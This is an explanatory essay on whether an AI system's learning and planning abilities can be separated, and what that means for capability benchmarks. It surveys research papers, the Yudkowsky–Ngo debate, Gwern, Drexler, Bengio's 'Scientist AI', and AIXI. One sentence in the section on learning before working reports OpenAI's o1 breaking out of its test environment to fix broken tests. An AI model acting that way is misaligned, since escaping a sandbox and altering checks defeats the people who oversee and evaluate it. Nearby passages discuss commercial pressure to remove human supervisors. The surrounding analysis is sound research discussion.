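# Can the ability to learn well be separated from the ability to plan, and what follows for measuring general capability in AI systems

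## What do learning and planning mean here, and how is each tested?

Researchers examine learning and planning, among other abilities, when they judge how capable an AI system is in general. Learning means using experience or examples to do better on something new. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out where it leads before carrying it out. Some researchers expect that a system that learns well enough will also plan well. Others think that engineers can build either ability without the other, and that either can fail while the other works. The disagreement matters for testing because a learning test can be short and cheap, while much of the work people want to give AI systems consists of long chains of dependent steps. If systems that learn well also plan well, a good score on the short test is some evidence that a system can do the longer work.

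Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) treat learning and planning separately in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their Google DeepMind framework is for measuring how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Learning is one of the framework's ten cognitive faculties and has six kinds, including forming concepts and picking up a skill by practice. Planning falls under another faculty, executive functions, which are the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. They describe planning as growing and pruning a decision tree, which means listing the possible actions, following each to its consequences and dropping the branches that go wrong.

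Execution is a separate ability that people often confuse with planning. It means carrying out the steps of a plan correctly. A cook who has a good recipe but burns the onions has failed at execution. Burnell and colleagues treat the production of text, speech and actions as a separate faculty because a system can, at least up to a point, be good at producing an output but bad at deciding which output to produce.

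### Two newcomers to a town

To work out where an action leads, a planner needs some way to predict its effects. A world model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work, good enough to make such predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have a homely example of what it is to have one and to lack one. It appears on the book's companion site, in If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*

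Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. To reach the hardware store, she turns left on Third Street and left again at the second stoplight, drives two more blocks and turns right into the parking lot. Beth studies a map of the town until she knows it.

Suppose the town has ten places worth visiting. To get from anywhere to anywhere, Alice must memorise a one-way route from each place to each of the other nine, which makes 90 routes. Beth needs one map. If an eleventh place opens, Alice has 20 more routes to memorise (ten there and ten back), while Beth has one more spot to mark. If a bridge closes, Alice can't use any route that crossed it, and nothing she has memorised will give her a detour. Beth can cross out the bridge on her map and work out another way round. However, Beth has to work out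 her route each time, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Alice may well be faster on the trips she knows.

Both women have learned something, but only Beth can use what she learned to plan. A test of ten drives from home to the hardware store would not reveal this difference, and Alice might score higher if the test measured speed.

A system can learn a map without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this in AI models. The researchers assigned ordinary words to the squares of a hidden grid and showed each model a long sequence of words, made by walking from square to neighbouring square, from which the layout could be reconstructed. In the models whose internals they could inspect, the internal representations came to mirror the grid. The researchers then gave examples of a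 simple rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked for the answer for a new word. Those models reached about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid and generally struggled. Four commercial models from 2025 (two versions each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5) did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

When the researchers wrote the grid's layout into the prompt, both Gemini models scored at ceiling, so the rule was not the cause. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a system holds it but cannot use it, and they do not count an inert representation as a world model. Their task requires a system to use a learned map once, without chaining moves, so it bears on the step between learning and planning but does not test planning itself. Developers have since released much stronger models.

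### When a language model can learn

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called parameters, or weights. It can learn at three different times, and it may learn well at one but not at another.

During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. When training stops, the developer usually freezes the weights and releases the model.

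If a user gives the model a few examples of a task within a session, it will often do the next one correctly. This is called in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as learning but not as training, because the model gets its answer from the examples without any change to its parameters. The context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, limits how much it can learn this way. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes how lessons in the same window can also interfere with each other, even though no parameters change.

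Learning across sessions means that what a system picks up on Monday still helps it on Tuesday. A language model on its own does not do this. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare it to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. *A Definition of AGI*, which scored GPT-5 at 57% of its standard for AGI, identified long-term memory storage as a critical deficit.

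Engineers have two ways around the problem. One is to leave the weights frozen and store notes outside the model. WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) describes a consumer version, where Google's assistant keeps facts about its user that the user can read, correct or delete. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests notes about work, using an agent (a model that acts, sees the result and acts again) that tried 97 tasks four times each. The tasks required knowledge the model lacked. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 6.4% of tries and did not improve with repetition. A store of experience added 3.9 percentage points (with an interval of 0.8 to 7.2), and a store of instruction added 10.6. So a system with frozen weights can learn across sessions, though the gains in this case were modest.

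The other way is to keep changing the weights after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one particular set of weights, so after an update they no longer describe the model in use.

The store of notes is part of the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that a score for "an agent" measures the model and the harness together. Burnell and colleagues still favour testing whole systems, because people use whole systems, but they admit that the result is odd, a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The choice of harness can decide the result when a test measures learning across sessions. The same frozen model will seem to retain nothing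 between sessions with one harness and to learn slowly with another.

### A learning test and a planning test

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a benchmark as a fixed set of inputs or environments for which the tester knows the desired outcome and can score the response. Anyone can run it on another system and compare the scores.

Here is a very small learning test. The tester shows three examples:

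- 3 8 5 → 5 8 3
- 1 4 → 4 1
- 7 2 6 9 → 9 6 2 7

and then asks what follows from 5 0 2 8. The rule is to reverse the row, so the answer is 8 2 0 5. (Swapping only the first and last numbers would also explain the first two examples, but the third rules it out.) There is next to nothing to plan, because anyone who has the rule has the answer. Chollet's own ARC puzzles do the same sort of thing with coloured grids.

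A system that gives the wrong answer 9 6 2 7 has copied the nearest example. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic in which copying a nearby example and combining information from the whole prompt lead to different answers. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer, a few were undecided, and the rest followed the rule. A benchmark on which copying succeeds would therefore overrate how well many models learn.

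In a planning test, the tester gives the solver the rules and asks for the moves. For example, suppose there are three blocks, with C on top of A and B on the table by itself. The solver may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. This small problem requires planning because the obvious first move is a mistake. Putting B straight onto C completes half the goal, but it buries A under both other blocks, so the solver has to undo it.

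The tester gives the solver all the rules, so there is nothing to discover. The tester can also make the puzzle much harder by adding blocks, which gives the solver no new rules to learn. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, and ten have nearly 59 million. To test execution instead, the tester provides the three correct moves and asks for the arrangement after each one.

A planning test scores whether the moves reach the goal, but a solver can reach the goal without planning. This block puzzle is old, and a model trained on it can recite the solution. Chollet objects to tests of skill in general because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill at a given task as they like. This is why Burnell and colleagues want test items that developers have never seen. Good tests of either ability are also still scarce. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced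 a public competition to design more of them, put learning and executive functions among the five abilities where the gap in evaluation is largest.

An AI system's score on a task such as reversing a row of digits matters mainly as a proxy, a measure people use in place of what they want to know. A proxy can work well for one population and fail for another. Chollet's example is chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can reasonably infer that the same person could learn other things. We can't infer this from a program's chess skill, even though the skill is real, because engineers can build it in directly. Psychologists call this issue construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures.

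### Three senses of "separable"

People who argue over whether learning and planning are separable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The weakest claim is that learning and planning can each be defined without mentioning the other. The digit puzzle and the block puzzle are enough to establish that. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related distinction between predicting the world and steering it toward an outcome in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They warn that even if a capable mind can be described mathematically as predictions plus a direction of steering, real AI systems need not contain a module for each. Predicting well often requires planning, as when a physicist has to design an experiment and build the apparatus to find out what will happen.

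A stronger claim is that learning and planning are separable in construction, meaning that engineers can build a system that has one ability and lacks the other. A basic satellite navigator, for example, plans routes over a map its maker supplied, and can do this for years without learning anything from the driving. It is much less obvious whether a system with broad abilities could plan without learning, or learn without planning.

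The remaining claim is that learning and planning are separable in scores, meaning that across existing systems, doing well on learning tests does not go with doing well on planning tests. Because this claim is about a population of systems, it can be false even when the two abilities are distinct. Suppose five hypothetical language models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on a learning test and, in the same order, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 on a planning test. The correlation is 1, the maximum. This could happen if each developer had more computing power than the last, and more computing power improved both abilities. The tests would still measure different things, but anyone could work out a model's planning score from its learning score.

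If we add a sixth system to the five language models, a conventional block-puzzle solver that scores 0 for learning and 100 for planning, the correlation drops to −0.01. So a correlation between the two abilities means little unless we know which systems it includes, and a high one does not show that a system built differently will fit the pattern.

### A record score and a month-long project

Suppose a developer reports a record score on a digit-puzzle learning test, and a manager is wondering whether to give the system a month-long project. What can the manager infer from the score?

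The digit puzzle result directly shows only that this model, in this harness, picks up unfamiliar rules within a session better than earlier systems did. The project requires that too, but it also requires learning across sessions, since the system must remember in week three what it found out in week one. It requires planning, because early choices will limit later ones, and reliable execution over many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no error is repaired, a chain of 100 dependent steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. A system that notices and fixes its own mistakes will do better, but the digit puzzle does not measure that ability either.

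Burnell and colleagues think a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long, many-step tasks, but they add that researchers still need to demonstrate such links between single faculties and real work. Even if the link holds, the manager has only a learning score and needs a further premise to infer planning ability from it. Strong learning may bring planning with it, in which case a record learning score is evidence of planning ability in any system whose score reflects how well it learns. Or the two scores may only have risen together so far. That pattern would support the inference for a system much like its predecessors, but would help little if the developer got the record by training specifically for the learning test.

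## Why do some researchers expect planning to come with learning, and why do others not?

On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging how general a system is by how much it learns, not how much it knows. This advice would let the manager rely on the learning score. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, but roughly, they count a system as more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. Steering in their sense includes planning, so judging generality by learning alone works only if planning comes with learning.

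People who worry about the dangers of AI have argued for years about whether planning comes with learning. Some of them hope to build a system that understands the world very well but pursues no goals, because it would be useful and probably easier to control. They usually frame the debate in terms of "agency", which covers more than planning. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, used the word to mean roughly having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods.

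A system can plan without being an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes an example from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Google Maps scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky calls this a tool. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Yudkowsky makes a similar point, with more alarm, in a comment on Ngo's written case: an AI that only produces plans becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a switch that connects its outputs to a motor. So showing that a system doesn't need agency may not show that it doesn't need planning.

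### Does finding things out take planning?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that good prediction takes steering in practice, though they think the two are easy to distinguish in theory. A physicist may have to design an experiment to predict well, and in their view even choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, is a kind of steering. The theoretical distinction is that two excellent forecasters will tend to agree about tomorrow's weather, because there is only one reality to check them against, while two excellent generals may steer toward opposite outcomes of the same war. For the same reason, a tester can check a prediction against the world but has to tell a planner what the goal is.

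Yudkowsky had already argued something similar in September 2021, in his text conversations with Ngo. He said that thinking up an experiment is planning, because the experimenter has to search for a set-up whose result will depend on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a houseplant is dying from either too much water or too little light. Watering it less and moving it to a sunny window on the same day may save it, but won't reveal the cause. To find the cause, the owner has to predict the result of each possible action under each hypothesis, then pick an action for which the predictions differ.

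One reply is that the learner need not run the experiments itself. Ngo pointed out that a file of results from a particle collider is very different from the video and audio from a body moving around in the world. Yudkowsky agreed in part. He said that an AI working only on observations it did not help produce would face a problem with an important piece removed, but that training might still produce an active experimenter if that were a simple solution.

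In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without agency. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. They would train it to explain what it observes rather than to achieve goals. They argue that generating hypotheses and designing good experiments don't require human-like agency, because researchers can use probabilistic predictions to design experiments. For instance, a researcher could ask the system how likely each outcome is under each theory, then run the experiment for which the theories' predictions differ most.

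This is a serious answer to the claim that understanding needs agency, but a weaker one to the claim that it needs planning. Someone or something still has to compare possible experiments by working out where each would lead, and that is planning, even if only one step deep. Bengio and colleagues evidently think agency could emerge in the system, because they also describe several measures to prevent it, such as fixing the training objective independently of any interaction with the real world. The Scientist AI is still a research plan, so it has no scores yet.

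The case for planning also applies to an AI that can't run experiments. Suppose an AI has to design a microscopic machine that nobody knows how to build, and can only read and think. It will have to decide which article to reread and which possibility to pursue, and it may have to stop and learn more boron chemistry before it can continue. None of these actions affects the outside world, but the AI has to choose them based on whether they will help it find a design. If the problem needs new insights, it is hard to see how a system could solve it without something like a plan for finding the answer. This version of the argument is harder to dismiss, but it applies to hard discoveries, and the digit puzzle takes almost no planning of this kind.

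Ngo answered that planning comes in degrees. He argued that a system could have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about affecting the world, depending on its training data, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying facilities. He argued that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been almost as hard as making millions, because nearly all the difficulty is in being able to make any. If Yudkowsky is right, a system that can plan a small experiment has most of what it needs to plan a large one, but on Ngo's view, success on the small one is weak evidence about the large one.

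### A learner that picks its own lessons

Gwern makes the reverse argument, that being able to act helps a system learn. A system that can choose its actions can also choose what to learn from, how long to think about it and what data to ask for next. For example, an image classifier with 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat doesn't need another photo of a dog, so it will learn faster if it can ask for cats than if it has to take whatever it is given.

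A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. On one toy problem that Gwern cites, the number needed to bring the error down to ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose a learner has to find the cut-off, between 0 and 1, above which a tester calls a number "large". If the tester labels randomly chosen numbers, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place the cut-off within a thousandth. If the learner can ask about any number it likes, it can start with 0.5, keep asking about the midpoint of whichever half contains the cut-off, and reach the same precision in ten questions.

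Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and allows that someone could accept the proof and still think the best tool and the best agent would be equally intelligent. His practical example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It reached professional level by predicting the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the records.

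Most of the choices on Gwern's list are small, though, such as which part of an image to examine, which photo to request, or how far to adjust the weights. A program can make such choices well without being able to plan a month's work, or even solve the block puzzle. Gwern also concedes that these systems are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and may use up data learning how to choose.

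Language models complicate the argument. In their first and longest stage of training, they learn to predict text that somebody else chose. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. People write down their plans, so a system that learns to predict what people write may also learn some planning. This link between learning and planning would depend on the data, so there would be no reason to expect it in a system trained on protein structures.

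*Agency in humans and AI* (2026) argues that intelligence developed in nature largely because agency gave organisms advantages in learning and solving problems. Like Gwern's argument, this one goes from agency to learning, but the manager needs to infer agency from learning. If planners make the best learners, the system with the top score on a learning test is probably a planner, but a system with a merely good score need not be. In the digit puzzle, the tester also picks the examples, which removes much of a planner's advantage.

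### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that engineers might build AIs "significantly more intelligent" than humans, in the sense of understanding the world, "but significantly less agentic". Yudkowsky thinks understanding and goal-directed reasoning have too much in common for this, just as nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well and find that it lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones. Many hard problems, he says, require a search for an input that leads to a high-scoring result, given ways to work out the result and score it. That is close to the definition of planning used here, with a world model to supply the results and a goal to supply the scores.

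Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly about people. Humans can design cars even though they have no brain region specialized for it, as they do for vision. The reasoning our ancestors used to make stone handaxes and deal with one another also works for proving theorems. Mathematicians work toward goals when they prove a smaller theorem in order to prove a larger one. Yudkowsky thinks people who don't know what two skills share will predictably overestimate how easily the skills can be separated.

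Ngo thought there was also a bias in the other direction, because we tend to lump different abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, for example, would be too quick to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear. So not knowing how the abilities work isn't a reason to favour either side.

Ngo's positive case rests on how training a language model differs from human evolution. Humans evolved under a constant need to survive, and their genes can't hold most of what their parents knew, so each person has to work most of it out again. Both pressures favour an animal that pursues goals in unfamiliar situations. A system trained to predict text faces neither, so Ngo would expect it to lack many of the mechanisms that people use to pursue goals. GPT-3 seemed to support this view, since it could do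 a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

Yudkowsky didn't accept GPT-3 as a counterexample. He thought it had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and that a system which reasoned more deeply would be different. The two sides roughly agreed that they could check for shallowness by giving the system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it failed. Yudkowsky started to offer an example, that a successor to GPT-3 might know 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He then remarked that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown the two abilities to be very close.

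In his written case later that month, Ngo rejected the sharp contrast between shallow and deep. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some from others, and if the patterns come from the real world it gradually acquires a world model. This concedes something important to the other side, because planning needs a world model and Ngo expects learning to produce one. But a planner also has to search through the model's predictions for a good sequence of actions, and nothing in Ngo's account makes that arrive at the same time. (Formal results point to a dependence in one direction: Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.)

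Yudkowsky told Ngo that his model of intelligence ruled out very little, and that his concern was what happens first if people build AI by anything like current methods. So he can grant that someone with enough knowledge could build a superb learner that cannot plan, but he expects that ordinary training won't produce one.

### New knowledge needs a planner that can use it

Another argument for the link starts from what learning is useful for. If you had completely forgotten tic-tac-toe, someone could tell you the rules and give you an hour to think before you played a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. You would probably do well without any practice games, because you could work out from the rules, for example, that the centre square is worth taking.

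A mind that plans only through habits picked up by practice might represent the rules of the new game perfectly, but it couldn't use that knowledge until it had developed habits for the game by trial and error. Such a mind would gain little from learning anything abstract ahead of time. Defenders of the link between learning and planning conclude that powerful abstract learning and a planner that can use any new idea are only worth having together, so a process that selects for useful minds will tend to produce both or neither.

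Sceptics answer that animals learn flexibly and benefit from it without language or mathematics. They think humans surpassed other animals by accumulating knowledge through culture, using learning and planning methods that other animals share. They add that computers have combined general-purpose computation with planning algorithms for decades without a great leap following. Ngo similarly thinks a big change in the basic algorithms between chimpanzees and humans is unlikely, because their brains are so alike and the two lineages split so recently. He thinks chimpanzees have considerable general intelligence but did not evolve to apply it to the skills we value.

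The tic-tac-toe argument explains well why a mind that doesn't use its knowledge would be wasteful, but such minds can exist. Lepori and colleagues found language models that had learned maps they could barely use. Evolution would presumably have penalised that waste, but training a model on puzzles where the rule gives away the answer penalises it much less.

### Learning first and working later

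Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of technology, thinks people link learning to acting because the two always go together in humans. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he points out that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. A child may learn fast but have few skills, while an adult with anterograde amnesia may be an expert who learns nothing new.

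In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler says that AI developers typically separate a system's learning from its use. They train a model, test it and then deploy it, and they can run millions of copies and update them all from pooled data. He extends this to general intelligence, which he describes as a large collection of services, including one that develops new services. In this picture, agents are one kind of product, and progress doesn't depend on them.

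Drexler is right about the stages, but separating them in time doesn't make the abilities independent. The expert with amnesia learned the expertise before losing the ability to learn. A frozen model that solves the block puzzle likewise got its planning ability from training, or from the programmers. Drexler's examples show that a system can keep doing things after it stops learning, while the manager is worried about a system that learns very well and can't plan, and neither the child nor the adult is an example of that. (A frozen model also goes on learning within a session, so the stages are less separate than they look.)

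Yudkowsky and Soares give a general reply to the tool view in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that developers are trying to make them more agentic because users want it. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Gwern adds that if a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a decision, improving the machine can at most double the speed of the process, so there will be pressure to remove the human. Drexler thinks the incentive to build agents is weaker. In his view, powerful agents are possible but add surprisingly little, because other ways of organising AI systems are equally capable.

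This part of the dispute is about what companies will build. Commercial pressure could make learning and planning improve together across the industry even if neither ability helped produce the other.

### Hours, weeks and months

Ngo described to Yudkowsky a hypothetical agent that would be brilliant in the short term but useless over longer periods. It is trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days, and it is very good at finding patterns in the results. When it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing. Ngo said that long-term memory is a specific skill, which this agent never had to acquire. He thought mathematics depends much more on pattern recognition than a chief executive's job does, since an executive needs memory, motivation and coherence over long periods.

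Yudkowsky doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL had trained with a window of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then worked with about 4,000. After that tenfold increase, a hundredfold one wouldn't surprise him. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising and would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one, though he expected it eventually. Both lengths are tiny by current standards, but how far a short-range skill can extend is still the right question.

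A comment by the researcher Carl Shulman on Ngo's written case suggests how such a stretch could happen without any change in planning. Reducing the error rate at each step can have a disproportionate effect on long chains of reasoning. In the earlier example of 100 dependent steps, raising each step's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of finishing from about 37% to about 90%. So the agent in Ngo's example might plan well and still fail its month-long task because of poor memory or execution. His example is good evidence that short tests can miss something, but it is much less clear that what they miss is planning.

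### How much of this is about the word "intelligence"?

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Yudkowsky and Soares define it in terms of predicting and steering, so by their definition a system that can't steer falls short of intelligence. When Ngo imagined a very intelligent system with little agency, he specified that by intelligence he meant understanding the world. Drexler thinks the word has two meanings, learning and doing, and Chollet's definition is about learning. Someone could agree with all of them about what a given machine can do and still be unable to say whether it is intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing on the If Anyone Builds It site that words are just words and that others may define intelligence differently in other contexts.

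Their own examples include systems that do one kind of work and little of the other. The stock market predicts company prices better than almost anyone, and the chess program Stockfish steers a game to checkmate better than any human. Nobody in this dispute denies that narrow systems like these can have one ability without the other. The disagreement is about broad systems.

Some of the disagreements are about facts, which a tester could investigate without settling what intelligence is. Yudkowsky expects that training a broad system to learn will also give it planning ability that nobody trained for, and Ngo doubts this. They also disagree about how far planning over hours carries over to planning over months. Gwern and Bengio disagree about whether the best learner has to choose its own actions, or whether a system that only answers questions can learn just as well.

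### What each side predicts for test scores

None of these writers present their argument as a forecast about benchmarks, so the predictions in the table are inferences from what they say. The predictions concern broad systems and assume that the tester uses problems the systems haven't seen.

| What the tester compares | If planning comes with learning | If the two are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and planning scores across many commercial language models | The scores rise together | The scores may still rise together, because developers work on both |
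| One model before and after extra training on learning tasks that involve no planning | Planning scores rise as well | Planning scores hardly move |
| Models with equal learning scores, on longer and longer planning puzzles with fixed rules | The models fall off at similar lengths | The models fall off at very different lengths |
| A learner that chooses its own examples and one that answers questions about data others chose | The chooser learns better, and its lead grows on harder problems | The question-answerer keeps up if people or simple software choose good data |
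| Tasks that last hours and tasks that last weeks, for a model trained only on the short ones | Success on long tasks follows soon after success on short ones | The model fails the long tasks until someone trains it for them |

The first row is the easiest to check but the least conclusive. The second is the most informative because it involves changing learning and observing the effect on planning. The fourth row tests Gwern's claim but would provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's, since a system could learn best by choosing its own examples and still plan only one step ahead.

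Superhuman mathematics by an AI would be compatible with both views, so it wouldn't support one side over the other. Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while still far from fully general. Yudkowsky replied that he had no trouble with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but drew the line at something like designing nanomachinery. He had also told Ngo that a superhuman theorem-prover might well not be agentic.

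Both sides can also explain away results that count against them. If a model learns well but plans badly, researchers who expect planning to come with learning can say that its learning was shallow. Those who think the abilities are separate can say that a model trained on learning alone plans well only because plans were hidden in its training data. Either explanation could be true in a particular case. Testers can make them harder to use as excuses by checking the training data for plans and by defining shallow learning before looking at the planning scores.

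## Can a machine have one ability without the other?

Narrow machines can have either ability without the other. A satellite navigator plans without learning, and a spam filter learns without planning. Broad systems are harder to judge, because the existing ones were trained in similar ways and usually have some of each ability. Theorists avoid this problem by defining idealised agents with unlimited computing power and then removing one ability.

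### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The rewards over the agent's whole life can add up to 1 at most. The agent's intelligence, written Υ, is:

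Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

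Legg and Hutter weight simple environments heavily because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification but supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can change with the programming language used to measure length, though they expect this to matter little for very capable machines. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general.

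The formula has no term for learning or planning. Both count only because they increase reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this by improving a very simple agent one piece at a time. The agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. It picks the action with the best expected next reward 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. One of their games rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The simple agent can't exploit this because its table leaves out its previous action. Extending the table to cover the last two turns fixes this by improving what the agent can learn.

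The improved agent then fails on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately. Climbing gives none, but on the next turn the agent slides down and collects a larger reward. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting twice. The agent has climbed a few times by accident, so its table already contains the reward that follows. It still rests, because it compares actions only by their next reward. When Legg and Hutter make it add up its estimates of the next two rewards, it climbs.

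So giving an agent a longer memory and making it look further ahead are separate improvements. Looking further ahead does depend on memory, since the agent uses the estimates in its table, but a longer memory alone doesn't make the agent look further ahead. An agent's Υ doesn't show which improvement it has, because the formula adds up rewards from every environment regardless of how the agent earned them.

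Legg and Hutter also discuss a planner that can't learn. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through possible moves. They write that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Deep Blue's Υ is very low because it earns high rewards in one fairly complex environment and almost none anywhere else.

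### AIXI, a learner joined to a planner

An agent called AIXI has the highest possible Υ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it from two existing theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers how to predict a sequence when you don't know what is producing it. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman, covers how to choose actions when you already know how the environment behaves. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls the two theories "otherwise unconnected" and writes the combined agent in one line, which looks like this without its subscripts:

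aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The final sum is the part of AIXI that learns. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. AIXI counts only the programs that fit everything it has seen so far, so each new observation rules some out. Shorter programs get more weight. If a 3-bit program and a 5-bit program both fit, the 3-bit one counts four times as much.

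Everything before the final sum is the planner. For each action it could take now, on turn k, AIXI averages over the observations and rewards that might follow (Σ), picks the best next action for each (max), and repeats this through turn m, its last turn. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The search is exhaustive, so it grows very fast with the number of turns. With only two possible actions and two possible responses per turn, looking ten turns ahead means checking more than a million sequences.

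Learning and planning can be built separately, even in the most intelligent agent that theorists have defined. One half of that agent, Solomonoff's predictor, learns to predict any source that a program could describe, and it doesn't choose any actions. The other half is a planner that, if given the true rules, finds the best actions without learning anything.

However, no computer can run AIXI, so the separation is only theoretical. The predictor's guarantee also applies to sequences it observes without affecting them, and Hutter writes that the convergence results are much weaker for an agent whose actions affect what it sees. A doctor choosing between two treatments is in that position, because she never observes how the patient would have done on the other treatment.

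### Replacing search with learning

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues ask how much of AIXI's search a general agent needs. Their variant, Self-AIXI, learns about its environment in the same way as AIXI, but it also learns to predict its own behaviour from its own actions. To value an action, AIXI has to find the best choice at every future turn. Self-AIXI instead assumes that it will keep behaving as it predicts, so it searches for the best action only once per turn.

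Suppose a walker comes to a fork. The left path leads to a prize of 0.6. The right path leads to a second fork, where one branch has a prize of 1 and the other has nothing. If the walker knows the layout and reasons like AIXI, it goes right, because it assumes it will choose well at the second fork. A walker that reasons like Self-AIXI may at first think it is equally likely to take either branch there. If so, it values the right path at 0.5 and goes left.

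Learning can replace search, one fork at a time. If this second walker reaches the second fork, it will take the branch with the prize, because that needs only one comparison. After a few such visits it will predict that it chooses well there, and once it puts the chance of that above 60%, it will turn right at the start.

But a walker that always goes left never reaches the second fork. Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI relies on a condition on the agent's behaviour that they conjecture but do not prove. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that the agent's predictions about itself must also converge on what it does. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to collect the right data. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, agree with an earlier critic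 that some of the original assumptions were unjustified. They repair the proof by making the agent act at random now and then, which would also let the walker reach the second fork. The resulting agent only gets close to optimal, because it never stops making random moves.

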